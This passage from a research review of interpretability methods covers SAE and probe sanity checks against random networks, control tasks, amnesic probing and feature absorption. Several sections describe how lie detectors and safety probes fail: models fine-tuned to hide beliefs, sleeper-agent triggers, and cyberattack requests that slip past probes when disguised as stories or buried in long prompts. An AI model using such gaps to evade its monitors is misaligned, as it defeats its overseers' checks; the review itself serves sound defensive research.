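The directions and the noise have changed, but $z$ is the same. If "papers" always has the same direction in the input, it also has a consistent direction in the output, which an SAE can learn just as easily.

A transformer also has steps that aren't plain multiplications, so Heap and colleagues passed artificial data and real word vectors through small random networks. They found that SAEs could rebuild the outputs from sparser codes than the inputs required, which suggests that random networks may create some sparse structure as well as preserve it. They did not determine which effect matters more in a full transformer.

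The features here reflect the input, much as gradient × input maps did, because the residual stream carries each token's vector forward whatever the weights are. Yona and Greenfeld's objection about handwritten digits also applies. An SAE feature for "papers" may correctly describe what a random network does with its input, so finding one there isn't necessarily an error.

Unlike guided backpropagation, a saliency method that was insensitive to the weights, SAEs found different kinds of features in trained and random networks. The average score did not capture this difference, so a high average is poor evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned, although it may have.

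### Comparing one trained network with many random ones

If the scores from the trained and random networks are close but not identical, researchers need to decide whether the difference is due to chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a standard statistical test. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photos of people in social situations. The usual analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photos, because it tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests.

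The paper repeats the salmon experiment on a BERT model with entirely random weights. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged the activations over each sentence. They then found the directions along which each layer's activations varied most and tested whether position along each direction correlated with whether the review was positive. Some of the correlations were significant at the 5 percent level. As in the salmon study, the researchers deliberately did not correct for the number of tests, and they expect that doing so would remove the significant results.

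They also trained a probe on the activations of the random BERT, and it predicted the sentiment better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests doesn't help here, because the activations do contain information about sentiment. Words like "awful" and "wonderful" enter the network as different vectors, and a probe can use that difference even after random layers have mixed it up. Comparing the probe with chance therefore doesn't show what the trained network adds.

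The proposed test makes that comparison directly. The researcher applies a method to the trained network and records a score $T_{\text{obs}}$, such as the probe's accuracy. They then apply the same method to $B$ random copies of the network and count how many score at least as well. The p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{random copies scoring at least } T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}$$

If training made no difference to the score, the trained network's score would be like that of one more random copy. With 20 random copies, each of the 21 networks would be equally likely to score highest, so the chance that the trained one does is 1 in 21, or about 0.048. That is just under the usual significance threshold of 0.05. With 19 copies, the chance would be exactly 0.05.

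But 20 copies are enough only if the trained network beats all of them. If one random copy does as well, p rises to 2/21, or 0.095. With 100 copies, four can do as well and p is still 5/101, just under 0.05. Testing several layers requires more copies. A researcher who tests all 12 layers of standard BERT and corrects strictly for the number of tests needs a p-value of about 0.004, which takes about 240 random copies.

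*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to three probing tasks, each time with 100 random copies:

- **Sentiment:** Probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin. None of the layers was distinguishable from the random copies, although the gap grew in the later ones.
- **Parts of speech:** Probes beat guessing at every layer, but only the middle layers beat the random copies.
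- **Geography:** Probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using the 160-million-weight Pythia model. Here the random copies kept the trained embeddings, which already explained about 45 percent of the variation in location. Random layers lowered this to about 38 percent by the end of the network, while the trained layers raised it slightly. The final layers clearly beat the random copies.

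The researchers warn against concluding that BERT's other layers contain no information about parts of speech. Much of that information comes from the tokens themselves, so a random network has it too. The test measures what training adds, and the result depends on which parts of the network the researcher randomises. Because the geography test keeps the trained embeddings, it measures only what training adds in the layers above them. A test that also randomised the embeddings would count their 45 percent as something the model learned.

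Tests on random copies of networks have revealed problems with other methods, including some that match a network's activations to the steps of a proposed algorithm. This testing takes little compute for probes, which train quickly, but more for SAEs, because each random network needs its own SAE.

### Freezing parts of the autoencoder

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did the opposite, keeping the language model trained and randomising parts of the SAE. They began with artificial data built from known features, which were 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. Each artificial activation was a sum of about 20 of these directions, with varying strengths. The SAEs also had 3,200 units, with a target of 20 active at a time.

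They measured reconstruction by explained variance:

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\bar{x}\rVert^2}$$

An SAE that always outputs the average activation $\bar{x}$ scores 0 for reconstruction, and one that reconstructs every activation perfectly scores 1. An SAE counted as having found a true feature if one of its units wrote in nearly the same direction as that feature.

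In the more realistic version of the data, some features were active on about 6 percent of inputs and others on about three in a million. All four SAE designs explained about 71 percent of the variance, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, and nearly all of those were among the most common. TopK, which keeps a fixed number of units on for every input, recovered 43 percent.

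When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them. BatchTopK, which fixes only the average number of active units over a batch of inputs, recovered 3 of the 3,200 features but still explained about 67 percent of the variance. Good reconstruction is possible without the true features because 3,200 directions are far more than are needed to span 100 dimensions, so many different combinations add up to nearly the same activation.

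The artificial features were independent of each other, which real features surely aren't, so Korznikov and colleagues also used a benchmark with correlated features. TopK again came closest to the true features, and the other designs did much worse despite good reconstruction.

Real activations have no list of true features to check against, so Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on the activations of two open language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, and compared them with SAEs that had some parts fixed at random values. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each unit is active, and a decoder, which holds the direction each unit writes. The table gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs at the middle layer of Gemma, with 160 units active on average.

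| SAE | What training can still change | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | Everything | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | The encoder, including when each unit switches on. The directions that units write stay random. | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | The encoder, and the written directions within about 37 degrees of their random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
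| Frozen encoder | The written directions and each unit's threshold. What each unit responds to stays random. | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Sparse probing picks the single unit that best separates two classes, such as positive and negative reviews, and measures how well a simple classifier does with that unit alone. Guessing would score 0.5. Causal editing changes the SAE's units to try to make the model output, for example, that Paris is in Japan, and checks that it still outputs French as the language spoken in Paris. The score averages how often the targeted fact changes and how often the others stay the same.

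Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the frozen SAEs match fully trained ones, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. These figures overstate the match, because each frozen score comes from whichever frozen SAE did best on that test. The frozen decoder scored 0.69 on probing but only 0.55 on editing, while the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.73 on editing but 0.66 on probing.

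In their own significance tests across two designs and three layers, the fully trained SAEs were also significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for sparse probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. The remaining comparisons can't show that the two are equal, because each SAE had only three training runs.

An auto-interpretability score depends only on when a unit is active. Training still shapes this in an SAE with a frozen or soft-frozen decoder, because the encoder is trained. These SAEs can learn to respond to anything the fully trained ones do, so they are a weak control for this test. The SAE with a frozen encoder is the proper control, since each of its units responds to a random direction. It did much worse, with only about 30 percent of its units scoring above 0.7, while the fully trained SAE averaged 0.90. A researcher who chose which units to show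 could still fill a paper with convincing examples from that 30 percent.

The causal editing scores are informative only at the middle layer of Gemma. Elsewhere, they can't distinguish a good SAE from a broken one. At a later layer of Gemma, every SAE, trained or frozen, scored between 0.49 and 0.51. An edit that changes nothing should score about 0.5, because it fails to change the targeted fact but leaves all the others alone. In one run on Llama, a frozen SAE failed to train. It explained none of the variance and scored at chance on probing, but still scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE.

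The sparse probing result is the most worrying of the three. The Gemma SAEs have 73,728 units, and with that many, some will track sentiment or programming language by chance. An SAE whose units respond to random directions reached 0.64, so most of the trained SAE's lead over guessing doesn't depend on what its encoder learned. However, the language model in this experiment is trained, and even a random direction through its activations can pick up some of what it has learned, so the 0.64 isn't evidence that the activations contain nothing.

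### Replies to the random comparisons

Heap and colleagues claim only that high average scores aren't proof of learned computation. They don't claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained networks, and their entropy results show a difference between trained and random networks that doesn't appear in the averages. Korznikov and colleagues likewise describe their paper as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict against the method.

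Anthropic researchers had already trained SAEs on a random network in *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023, Transformer Circuits Thread), the paper that introduced many people to SAEs. They shuffled the entries within each weight matrix of a one-layer transformer, which kept the same weights but scrambled their positions. The SAE found many single-token features, such as "span" and "file". Other features were active on seemingly arbitrary parts of code or mathematical text, and the researchers couldn't find sensible interpretations for them. They concluded that training gives the activations a richer structure than the text alone would.

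They reached that conclusion by reading the features, which is how people came to trust saliency maps. Heap and colleagues also say the paper found that auto-interpretability scores separated the trained one-layer model from the random one. This fits their own finding that the gap between trained and random networks is wider in small models. The result gives little reassurance about large models, which researchers most want to understand.

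Bricken and colleagues make a better argument, based on how features affect the model's output. An SAE is trained only on activations at one point in the network, not on how later layers use them. So if a feature that is active on DNA sequences also raises the probability of tokens like "AGT", SAE training can't have produced the match. When a language model used a feature's label to predict which tokens the feature would promote, it was right 74 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for ordinary neurons and 50 percent for guessing. A random network would probably fail this test, because its output layers haven't learned which tokens tend to follow others.

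The gap between trained and random networks was clearer in chess. According to Heap and colleagues, Adam Karvonen and others found in 2024 that SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from models trained on board games than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is unusual because a rare word such as "serendipitous" has a meaning of its own, so an SAE can find something meaningful even in a network that merely passes words along. In a list of chess moves, no single token stands for a knight fork. Detecting one requires working out the position of the pieces, which a random network can't do. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends testing probes on the same kind of task, one whose answer can't be read from the tokens.

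If that is right, the random networks did well because the test was easy. Much of the auto-interpretability score comes from features for single words, which random networks also keep. Scoring features on properties that can't be inferred from a single word, or reporting entropy alongside the score, would fix this.

Other researchers have since examined the measurements themselves. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, argue that the usual scores mix up how good the written label is with how interpretable the feature is, and they set out to assess features without writing labels first. Chanin, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested the measures in SAEBench and found two too unreliable to use and the others noisier than researchers had assumed. Both papers support the view that existing scores are too crude to settle whether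 SAEs pass the random comparisons, but neither shows that they do.

At least one method published in 2026 gives clearly different results on trained and random networks. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for features directly in a model's activations, without training an SAE. In untrained versions of Qwen 3.5 4B and Gemma 3 4B, none of the 175 features tested reached the score the paper requires. In an untrained Mistral 7B, 11 did. The paper attributes the scores that remain above chance to similarities between input embeddings that survive random layers, and says the effect is stronger in Mistral because of its smaller vocabulary. When the method searched the untrained Mistral without target features, it returned one candidate, a group of unrelated tokens including "widely", "itched" and "EqualTo".

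Random comparisons can also change what a researcher claims. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) used an SAE to detect how fine-tuning (further training on examples) had changed a model. The change was about 16 standard deviations outside the variation between training runs. Citing Korznikov and colleagues as the reason, the researchers then repeated the analysis with an encoder of 32,768 random directions, set to about the same sparsity. The random encoder detected the change just as strongly, at about 17 standard deviations on a slightly different measure.

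They decided not to call the result an SAE signature because a random projection detects it equally well. They also point out that they drew only one set of random directions. The random encoder needs no training, so drawing 20 sets would have been easy.

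## Does a probe show what a model uses or only what can be read out?

Probes can succeed even on a BERT with random weights, so high accuracy doesn't show that a network learned the probed property in training. It also doesn't show that the network uses the information. Researchers who probe language models have argued about this since about 2019, and it matters more now that developers use probes to look for lies and malicious requests.

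### How a linear probe works

A linear probe is the simplest kind. For a yes-or-no property, it takes an activation $h$ and computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training leaves the model unchanged and adjusts only $w$ and $b$, until $p$ is close to 1 for examples with the property and close to 0 for the rest. High accuracy on new examples means that a weighted sum of the activations can pick out something that goes along with the label. That may be the property itself or something that happens to accompany it in the data.

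Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, built a task that separates the information a network holds from the information the task requires. The network takes two strings of letters and outputs whether they begin with the same letter, a or b. Some strings also contain a c, which doesn't affect the answer.

Suppose a network stores each string as two numbers. The first is +1 if the string begins with a and −1 if it begins with b, and the second is 1 if the string contains a c and 0 if not. So "acb" becomes (1, 1) and "ba" becomes (−1, 0). To decide whether two strings begin with the same letter, the network multiplies their first numbers, and a negative product means "different". A probe with weights (0, 1) detects perfectly whether a string contains a c. If we set the second number to 0 for every string, the probe can only guess, but the network's answers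 stay the same because it doesn't use that number.

Real networks also kept useless information. Ravichander and colleagues inserted the c into half the strings at random, and a probe still detected it well above chance. Smaller networks kept less of this information.

They also trained models to judge whether one English sentence follows from another, using only pairs of past-tense sentences, so tense couldn't help with the task. Yet a probe on one of these models distinguished past from present 82.8 percent of the time, compared with 82.9 percent for a model trained on ordinary pairs. Most of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the models started with. With random starting vectors, accuracy fell to about 63 percent in both cases, still above the 50 percent expected from guessing.

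### Did the probe learn the task by itself?

A flexible enough probe can also learn a task with little help from the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this on ELMo, an early language model. The real task was to label each word's part of speech, using 45 tags. In the control task, every word in the vocabulary got a random tag and kept it, so "cat" might always be tag 17. A probe can only do well on this by memorising words. They defined

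$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes do equally well on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units can memorise almost any labelling, so its 97.3 percent accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Judging by selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

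*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks as trivial memorisation exercises unlike real language, because they would require "love" to be always a noun or always a verb. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers an alternative that scores how compactly a probe can encode the labels given the activations. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new kind of probe reached 74 percent on a control task, so it looked like the least selective probe tested, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite.

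Even a perfect control task wouldn't show whether the network uses the information. The two-weight probe for the letter c couldn't memorise random labels for many strings, so it would be highly selective even though the network doesn't use the c.

### Removing the property

Amnesic probing tests for use directly. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) erased a property from BERT's activations and checked whether BERT could still predict words. For a probe with a single direction $w$, the erasure is

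$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

If $h$ is (3, 4) and $w$ is (1, 0), erasing $w$ from $h$ leaves (3, 4) − 3 × (1, 0) = (0, 4). One pass rarely removes everything a probe can use to predict the label, so they trained a new probe on what was left, erased its directions too, and repeated this until a probe did no better than always guessing the most common label. Deleting any directions does damage, so they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison.

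BERT predicted about 94 percent of words correctly before any erasure.

| Erased property | Probe accuracy before erasure | Directions removed | Word prediction after erasure | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
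| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Grammatical relations | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

Elazar and colleagues found that probes detected the start of a phrase with 85 percent accuracy, but erasing that information did not hurt the model's performance. They found no correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of erasure across the six properties they studied, though six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

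The result for grammatical relations is weak, because BERT's activations have only 768 dimensions and removing any 738 of them ruins its predictions. The phrase result depends on whether BERT can see the word it is predicting, as it could in the table. When the researchers hid the word, as in BERT's training, erasing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by about 1 point, while erasing random directions lowered it by less than half a point.

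Barez and colleagues add that unchanged behaviour after erasure doesn't prove the model wasn't using the information, because it may hold a second copy or reach the same answer another way. Erasure can also leave traces of the property or remove other properties along with it.

### Did probing learn sooner than saliency research?

Hewitt and Liang's control tasks for probes appeared about a year after the saliency tests of Adebayo and colleagues, although Hewitt and Liang credit Zhang and Bowman with using random networks as a comparison for probes in 2018, the same year as the saliency tests. Probing researchers then moved on faster than saliency researchers. Within nine months of the control tasks, Ravichander and Elazar had shifted the question from whether a probe reads the activations to whether the model uses what the probe reads. Belinkov (2021) reviewed probing's limitations in *Probing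 Classifiers*.

At least one recent paper applies some of this lesson. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. To control for this, the paper trains other probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. All 50 of its main probes beat these controls.

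However, Barez and colleagues still felt the need in 2026 to recommend control tasks, simple probes and causal tests as standards. The probes that developers most want to rely on show why these standards are needed.

### Probes for harmful requests and lies

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Accuracy was above 98 percent on held-out examples from the same datasets but fell sharply on new datasets. One probe on Llama 3.1 70B dropped from 99.4 percent accuracy to 0.5 percent when tested on HarmBench, which contains only harmful requests, so it labeled nearly all of them harmless.

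To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues rewrote harmful requests as harmless ones with nearly the same wording, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged most of them. When a language model rephrased the harmless versions, the probes correctly classified 83 to 100 percent of them as harmless. A classifier that only counts words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes, but only on the original datasets. This shows that the original test was easy, but it doesn't show that the probes were counting words.

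Lie detectors have the same weakness. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.3 70B questions such as whether the 1969 Moon landing was staged. The model answered each question twice, once as a helpful assistant and once when told to play a conspiracy theorist. They scored each probe by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a true answer above a false one, where 0.5 is guessing. Most earlier probes scored between 0.86 and 0.94.

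But a probe could get those scores by detecting the instruction, so the researchers placed both answers after the same conspiracy-theorist instruction. One probe's score fell from 0.86 to 0.44. Another, which reads the model's reply to the question "Did you lie?", fell from 0.90 to 0.33. A third, trained on true and false answers to identical prompts, stayed at 0.90.

They then tested whether the probes measure truth or obedience to instructions. The model had to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the probes scored "(13)", which is correct but breaks the rule, against "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. All but one of the earlier probes usually scored the wrong answer higher. The exception had ranked wrong answers above correct ones on the original questions.

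Von Klinski and colleagues trained their own probe partly on examples where the model had been told to answer wrongly, so its perfect 1.0 on the brackets test is unsurprising. Its 0.98 on the persona questions is better evidence because the training data included no personas. The researchers still expect other misleading cues to remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three of their tests for misleading cues but scored only 0.17 when both answers followed the persona instruction.

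Lies are even harder to detect in models that learn to lie in training. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute fine-tuned models to hide something, for example a belief that the user is a woman. They checked for the belief in the model's written reasoning and in other tasks, such as whether it used feminine endings when translating the user's words into French. The median balanced accuracy of one widely used probe design fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on these models, barely above guessing. Part of the drop came from the cut-off score for calling something a lie, since AUROC, which doesn't depend on a cut-off, fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. They also found a mistake in how the original study of that probe set its cut-off. Correcting it lowered the share of lies caught, at 1 percent false alarms, from at least 96 percent to 73.2 percent.

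In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) doubt that anyone has the right data to test such a detector. They argue that a model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice may only be reacting to a trigger, and that a model playing a liar may only be following instructions. A prompt might even change what the model takes to be true. Von Klinski and colleagues avoid part of this problem by defining a lie as any statement that contradicts the default assistant's beliefs. If a model is playing a conspiracy theorist, a probe that follows the character's beliefs may be reading the model correctly, but it is no use for catching falsehoods.

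### Changing the model along the probe's direction

Researchers can also test a probe by steering, which means adding its direction to the activations while the model runs. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), steering along a direction learned from correct and incorrect answers shifted results by 9.1 percentage points, while random and perpendicular directions had no significant effect. This is good evidence that the direction affects the model's behavior.

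A direction that detects a concept well may still steer the model poorly. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared detection and steering for truthfulness and sentiment, and found that the best direction for each differed in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. When *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted probes to directions that strongly influence the model, steering improved substantially and median accuracy fell only from 93.8 to 90.4 percent. So unrestricted probes pick up some patterns that predict the label but barely affect the output.

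Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) report a stronger separation in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*. They traced which transcoder features in Gemma 2 2B contributed to a toxicity probe's score and which contributed to the next word. Removing features that contributed only to the probe cut its score by more than half and never changed the next word. But this result partly follows from the method, because the probe-only group excluded every feature that the tracing linked to the next word. When they removed the features that contributed to both, the probe's score fell by a similar amount and the next word changed 38 percent of the time.

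### Using a probe only as a detector

If a probe is only meant to raise an alarm, it may not matter whether the model uses the information the probe reads. Barez and colleagues make this case with sleeper agents, models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears. In 2024, Monte MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic took the difference between a model's activations for "yes" and "no" answers to questions like "Are you doing something dangerous?" This direction detected triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 0.99, without anyone needing to claim that it was part of the mechanism.

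At Google DeepMind, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) put this approach into practice in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They trained probes to flag requests for help with cyberattacks and tested them on kinds of input absent from training. A plain linear probe that averages over all tokens missed 99 percent of attacks buried in very long prompts, because the harmless text diluted the signal. The probe they selected, which uses the highest score from any short stretch of text, missed 3 percent. Its overall error was close to that of Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a judge, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. It still missed 42 percent of attacks that a language model had disguised as stories.

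This defence is sound when researchers can check the labels. Security experts can read a request and decide whether it is an attack, so researchers could detect the long-prompt probe's failure in testing and fix it. But a deception label depends on what the model believes, which is what the probe is supposed to reveal. The sleeper-agent result doesn't settle the matter, because a probe built in nearly the same way scored only 0.55 on von Klinski's original persona questions.

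Cooney and colleagues think lie detectors could plausibly help as one auditing tool among many, even if the detectors respond to general misbehaviour rather than lying. They think current detectors are far from being able to support, with 95 percent confidence, a claim such as "this model does not believe it has goal G".

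## Which features come from the method and not from the model?

A probe tests for a property that a researcher has chosen, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns its features in training. The sparsity penalty and the number of units shape those features along with the language model, so a feature that seems to describe the model can be partly a product of the autoencoder's training. Guided backpropagation, a saliency method that failed the 2018 randomisation tests, had a similar problem, and researchers worked out where its sharp pictures came from.

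### A rule that redraws the image

The plain gradient and guided backpropagation differ only at the ReLU steps. On the backward pass, the plain gradient blocks the signal at every unit that was off for the image. Guided backpropagation also discards any signal that is itself negative:

$$T_{\text{plain}} = R\cdot\mathbf{1}[y>0], \qquad T_{\text{guided}} = R\cdot\mathbf{1}[y>0]\cdot\mathbf{1}[R>0]$$

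Here $y$ is the unit's input, $R$ is the signal from the layer above, $T$ is the signal passed to the layer below, and each $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. If three units have inputs 2, −1 and 3 and receive signals −4, 5 and 1, the plain gradient passes on −4, 0 and 1. Guided backpropagation passes on 0, 0 and 1, which removes the evidence that the first unit lowered the score.

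Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, proved that guided backpropagation approximately rebuilds the input image in a simple network with random weights. A patch of two pixels with values (1, 0) shows why. Suppose four filters point in the directions (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and each appears twice, once with an output weight of +1 and once with −1. Only the first two filters and their copies are active for this patch. The plain gradient adds up the active filters times their weights, which cancel to zero. Guided backpropagation drops the copies with negative weights, leaving (1, 1) + (1, −1) = (2, 0), which points in the same direction as the patch.

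In a real random network the weights don't cancel exactly, so the plain gradient gives noise while guided backpropagation gives a copy of the picture. Choosing a different class changes the output weights but not which filters are active, so the copy stays the same. The effect depends on filters that each cover only a small patch of the image. When Nie and colleagues connected every hidden unit to the whole image, 70,000 units gave a worse copy than 64 small filters.

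In a trained network, guided backpropagation recovers only part of the image. Trained filters don't respond to some patches, such as those without edges, so much of the background disappears and the animal stands out. This is weak evidence that the network is concentrating on the animal, because the map can stay much the same when the classification changes. Nie and colleagues made a tiny change to a photo of a panda so that VGG-16, an image classifier, labelled it "busby", a tall fur hat. The plain gradient map changed a great deal, but the guided map hardly changed. The guided map also stayed much the same when they kept the trained convolutional layers and randomised the later layers, which combine the filters' responses into a class.

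They conclude that guided backpropagation is, in principle, unrelated to the network's decisions. This is slightly overstated for trained networks, because the trained filters determine which patches remain in the map. That may be why the method did well when Binder and colleagues blurred the regions it highlighted. But the map can't explain why the network chose "panda" over "busby", and people were using it to answer questions like that.

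### More units, narrower features

The sparsity penalty is the SAE's counterpart to the discarded negative signals. One of its effects is feature splitting, in which a feature for mathematics may be replaced by separate features for algebra and geometry when researchers make the SAE larger. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found that an SAE trained on Gemma 2 2B had one feature for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens starting with a capital "L". They don't consider this a problem in itself, since a researcher can easily find both features and may want either one combined feature or two separate ones.

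A transcoder's features can be too specific to show how a model does something in general. Ameisen and colleagues expected to find a feature in their cross-layer transcoder that makes Claude 3.5 Haiku produce the word "during". They wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all twelve, but each feature was active on only some of them. Features also became less general as the transcoder grew.

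They reply that useful concepts exist at several levels, and that each narrow feature may stand for a real kind of context in which "during" comes next. They grouped related features by hand, which takes a lot of work and probably loses information. Grouping also makes it harder to tell whether a mechanism carries over between prompts, because different members of the group may be active each time.

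A larger SAE isn't just a more detailed version of a smaller one. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask (2025) inserted units from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some improved the smaller SAE's performance, so it had been missing information. Others could replace units it already had. Leask also trained SAEs on the directions that another SAE's units write and found that many of these directions could be broken into parts. Bart Bussmann and others had used the same technique to break a feature for Einstein into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

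The small SAE's list of features was therefore incomplete, and the large SAE's features were not basic parts. The paper advises researchers to look for basic parts with other methods or to choose the SAE size that suits the task. This advice is reasonable, but researchers who follow it can no longer say that the model "has" a certain number of features.

### A "US cities" feature without New York

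Feature splitting does little harm if the narrow features together cover what the broad one covered. In feature absorption, the broad feature remains but stops responding to some of its cases. For example, a feature may seem to track US cities but stay inactive on New York.

The SAE's loss favors this. Suppose a model represents "US city" as a direction $c$ and "New York" as a perpendicular direction $n$, both of length 1. The activation is then $c$ for Chicago and $c+n$ for New York. The table compares two SAEs, each with a unit for US cities and a unit for New York.

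| Text | Activation | Strengths in an SAE with separate units | Strengths in an SAE with absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | $c$ | City 1, New York 0 | City 1, New York 0 |
| New York | $c+n$ | City 1, New York 1 | City 0, New York 1.41 |

In the SAE with absorption, the New York unit writes a direction halfway between $c$ and $n$, so at strength 1.41 it rebuilds $c+n$ by itself. Both SAEs reconstruct both activations perfectly, but on New York the strengths add up to 2 without absorption and 1.41 with it. The SAE with absorption therefore has the lower loss for any sparsity penalty above zero. A person who labels the city unit from its strongest examples sees Chicago, Houston and Boston and writes "US cities", because those examples don't show that the unit stays off for New York.

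Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption in artificial data with known features. When four features occurred independently, the SAE learned one unit for each. When one feature occurred only alongside another, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific one and still learned the other two correctly. The hierarchy in the data and the sparsity penalty are enough to cause absorption, even when every feature is a simple direction.

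Chanin and colleagues used spelling as a test in Gemma 2 2B because everyone agrees on a word's first letter. One SAE feature seemed to detect tokens starting with "s" but was inactive on "short", where a feature for the word itself was active instead. The "short" feature's direction contained only about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the first feature's did. But the "short" feature was about five times as strong on that token as the first feature usually is on others, so it contributed a similar amount. Ablating it affected the model's spelling answer much more than ablating any other feature. When the researchers first removed the "starts with S" part from its direction, ablating it no longer had a significant effect. This is causal evidence that the missing information had moved into the "short" feature.

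"A is for Absorption" found absorption in every SAE tested on a language model, including hundreds of public ones. Absorption was more common in wider and sparser SAEs, and no SAE feature matched a linear probe at detecting first letters. The paper's measure probably misses cases, because it counts only those where one absorbing feature clearly dominates and the main feature is completely off. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma, where attention has already moved the letter information to another token.

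Spelling is a narrow test, but the same loss applies to any concept with common special cases. A feature for deception could be inactive on the kinds of deception that have their own features, and a monitor that relied on it would miss them. This may also explain why some of the features Tian and colleagues found were inactive on passages that fit their labels, despite scoring well for interpretability.

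### Too few units

Narrower SAEs have less absorption but more feature hedging. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) showed in *Feature Hedging* that when an SAE has too few units for all the features in the data, its units mix in pieces of the features that have no unit of their own. The squared reconstruction error causes this mixing.

In one of their set-ups, a single unit has to represent two features of length 1. The first occurs alone 30 percent of the time, and both occur together 10 percent of the time. If the unit's direction matches the first feature exactly, it makes no error when that feature is alone but misses the second feature completely when both occur, for an average squared error of 0.10. Tilting the direction about 17 degrees towards the second feature adds a small error when the first is alone, but reduces the error much more when both occur. The average falls to 0.07,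 so training favours the mixed direction. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't help, because the second feature occurs only when the unit is already on.

To look for hedging in real SAEs, the researchers added 64 units to SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B and continued the training. If the old units had been carrying pieces of the new features, they should lose those pieces. The old units did shift along the new units' directions, by more than they shifted along random ones. Hedging was much worse in SAEs with 4,096 units or fewer, but still present at 65,536, the largest size they tried. In one case they added a single unit, which learned to respond to style sheets linked from web pages. The old unit that changed most responded to "rel", a piece of web code used in such links.

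Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, try to repair absorption. Training requires the first 128 units, say, to reconstruct the activation on their own, then the first 512, and so on up to the full set:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \beta_m\left(\lVert x-\hat{x}_m\rVert_2^2 + \lambda S_m\right)$$

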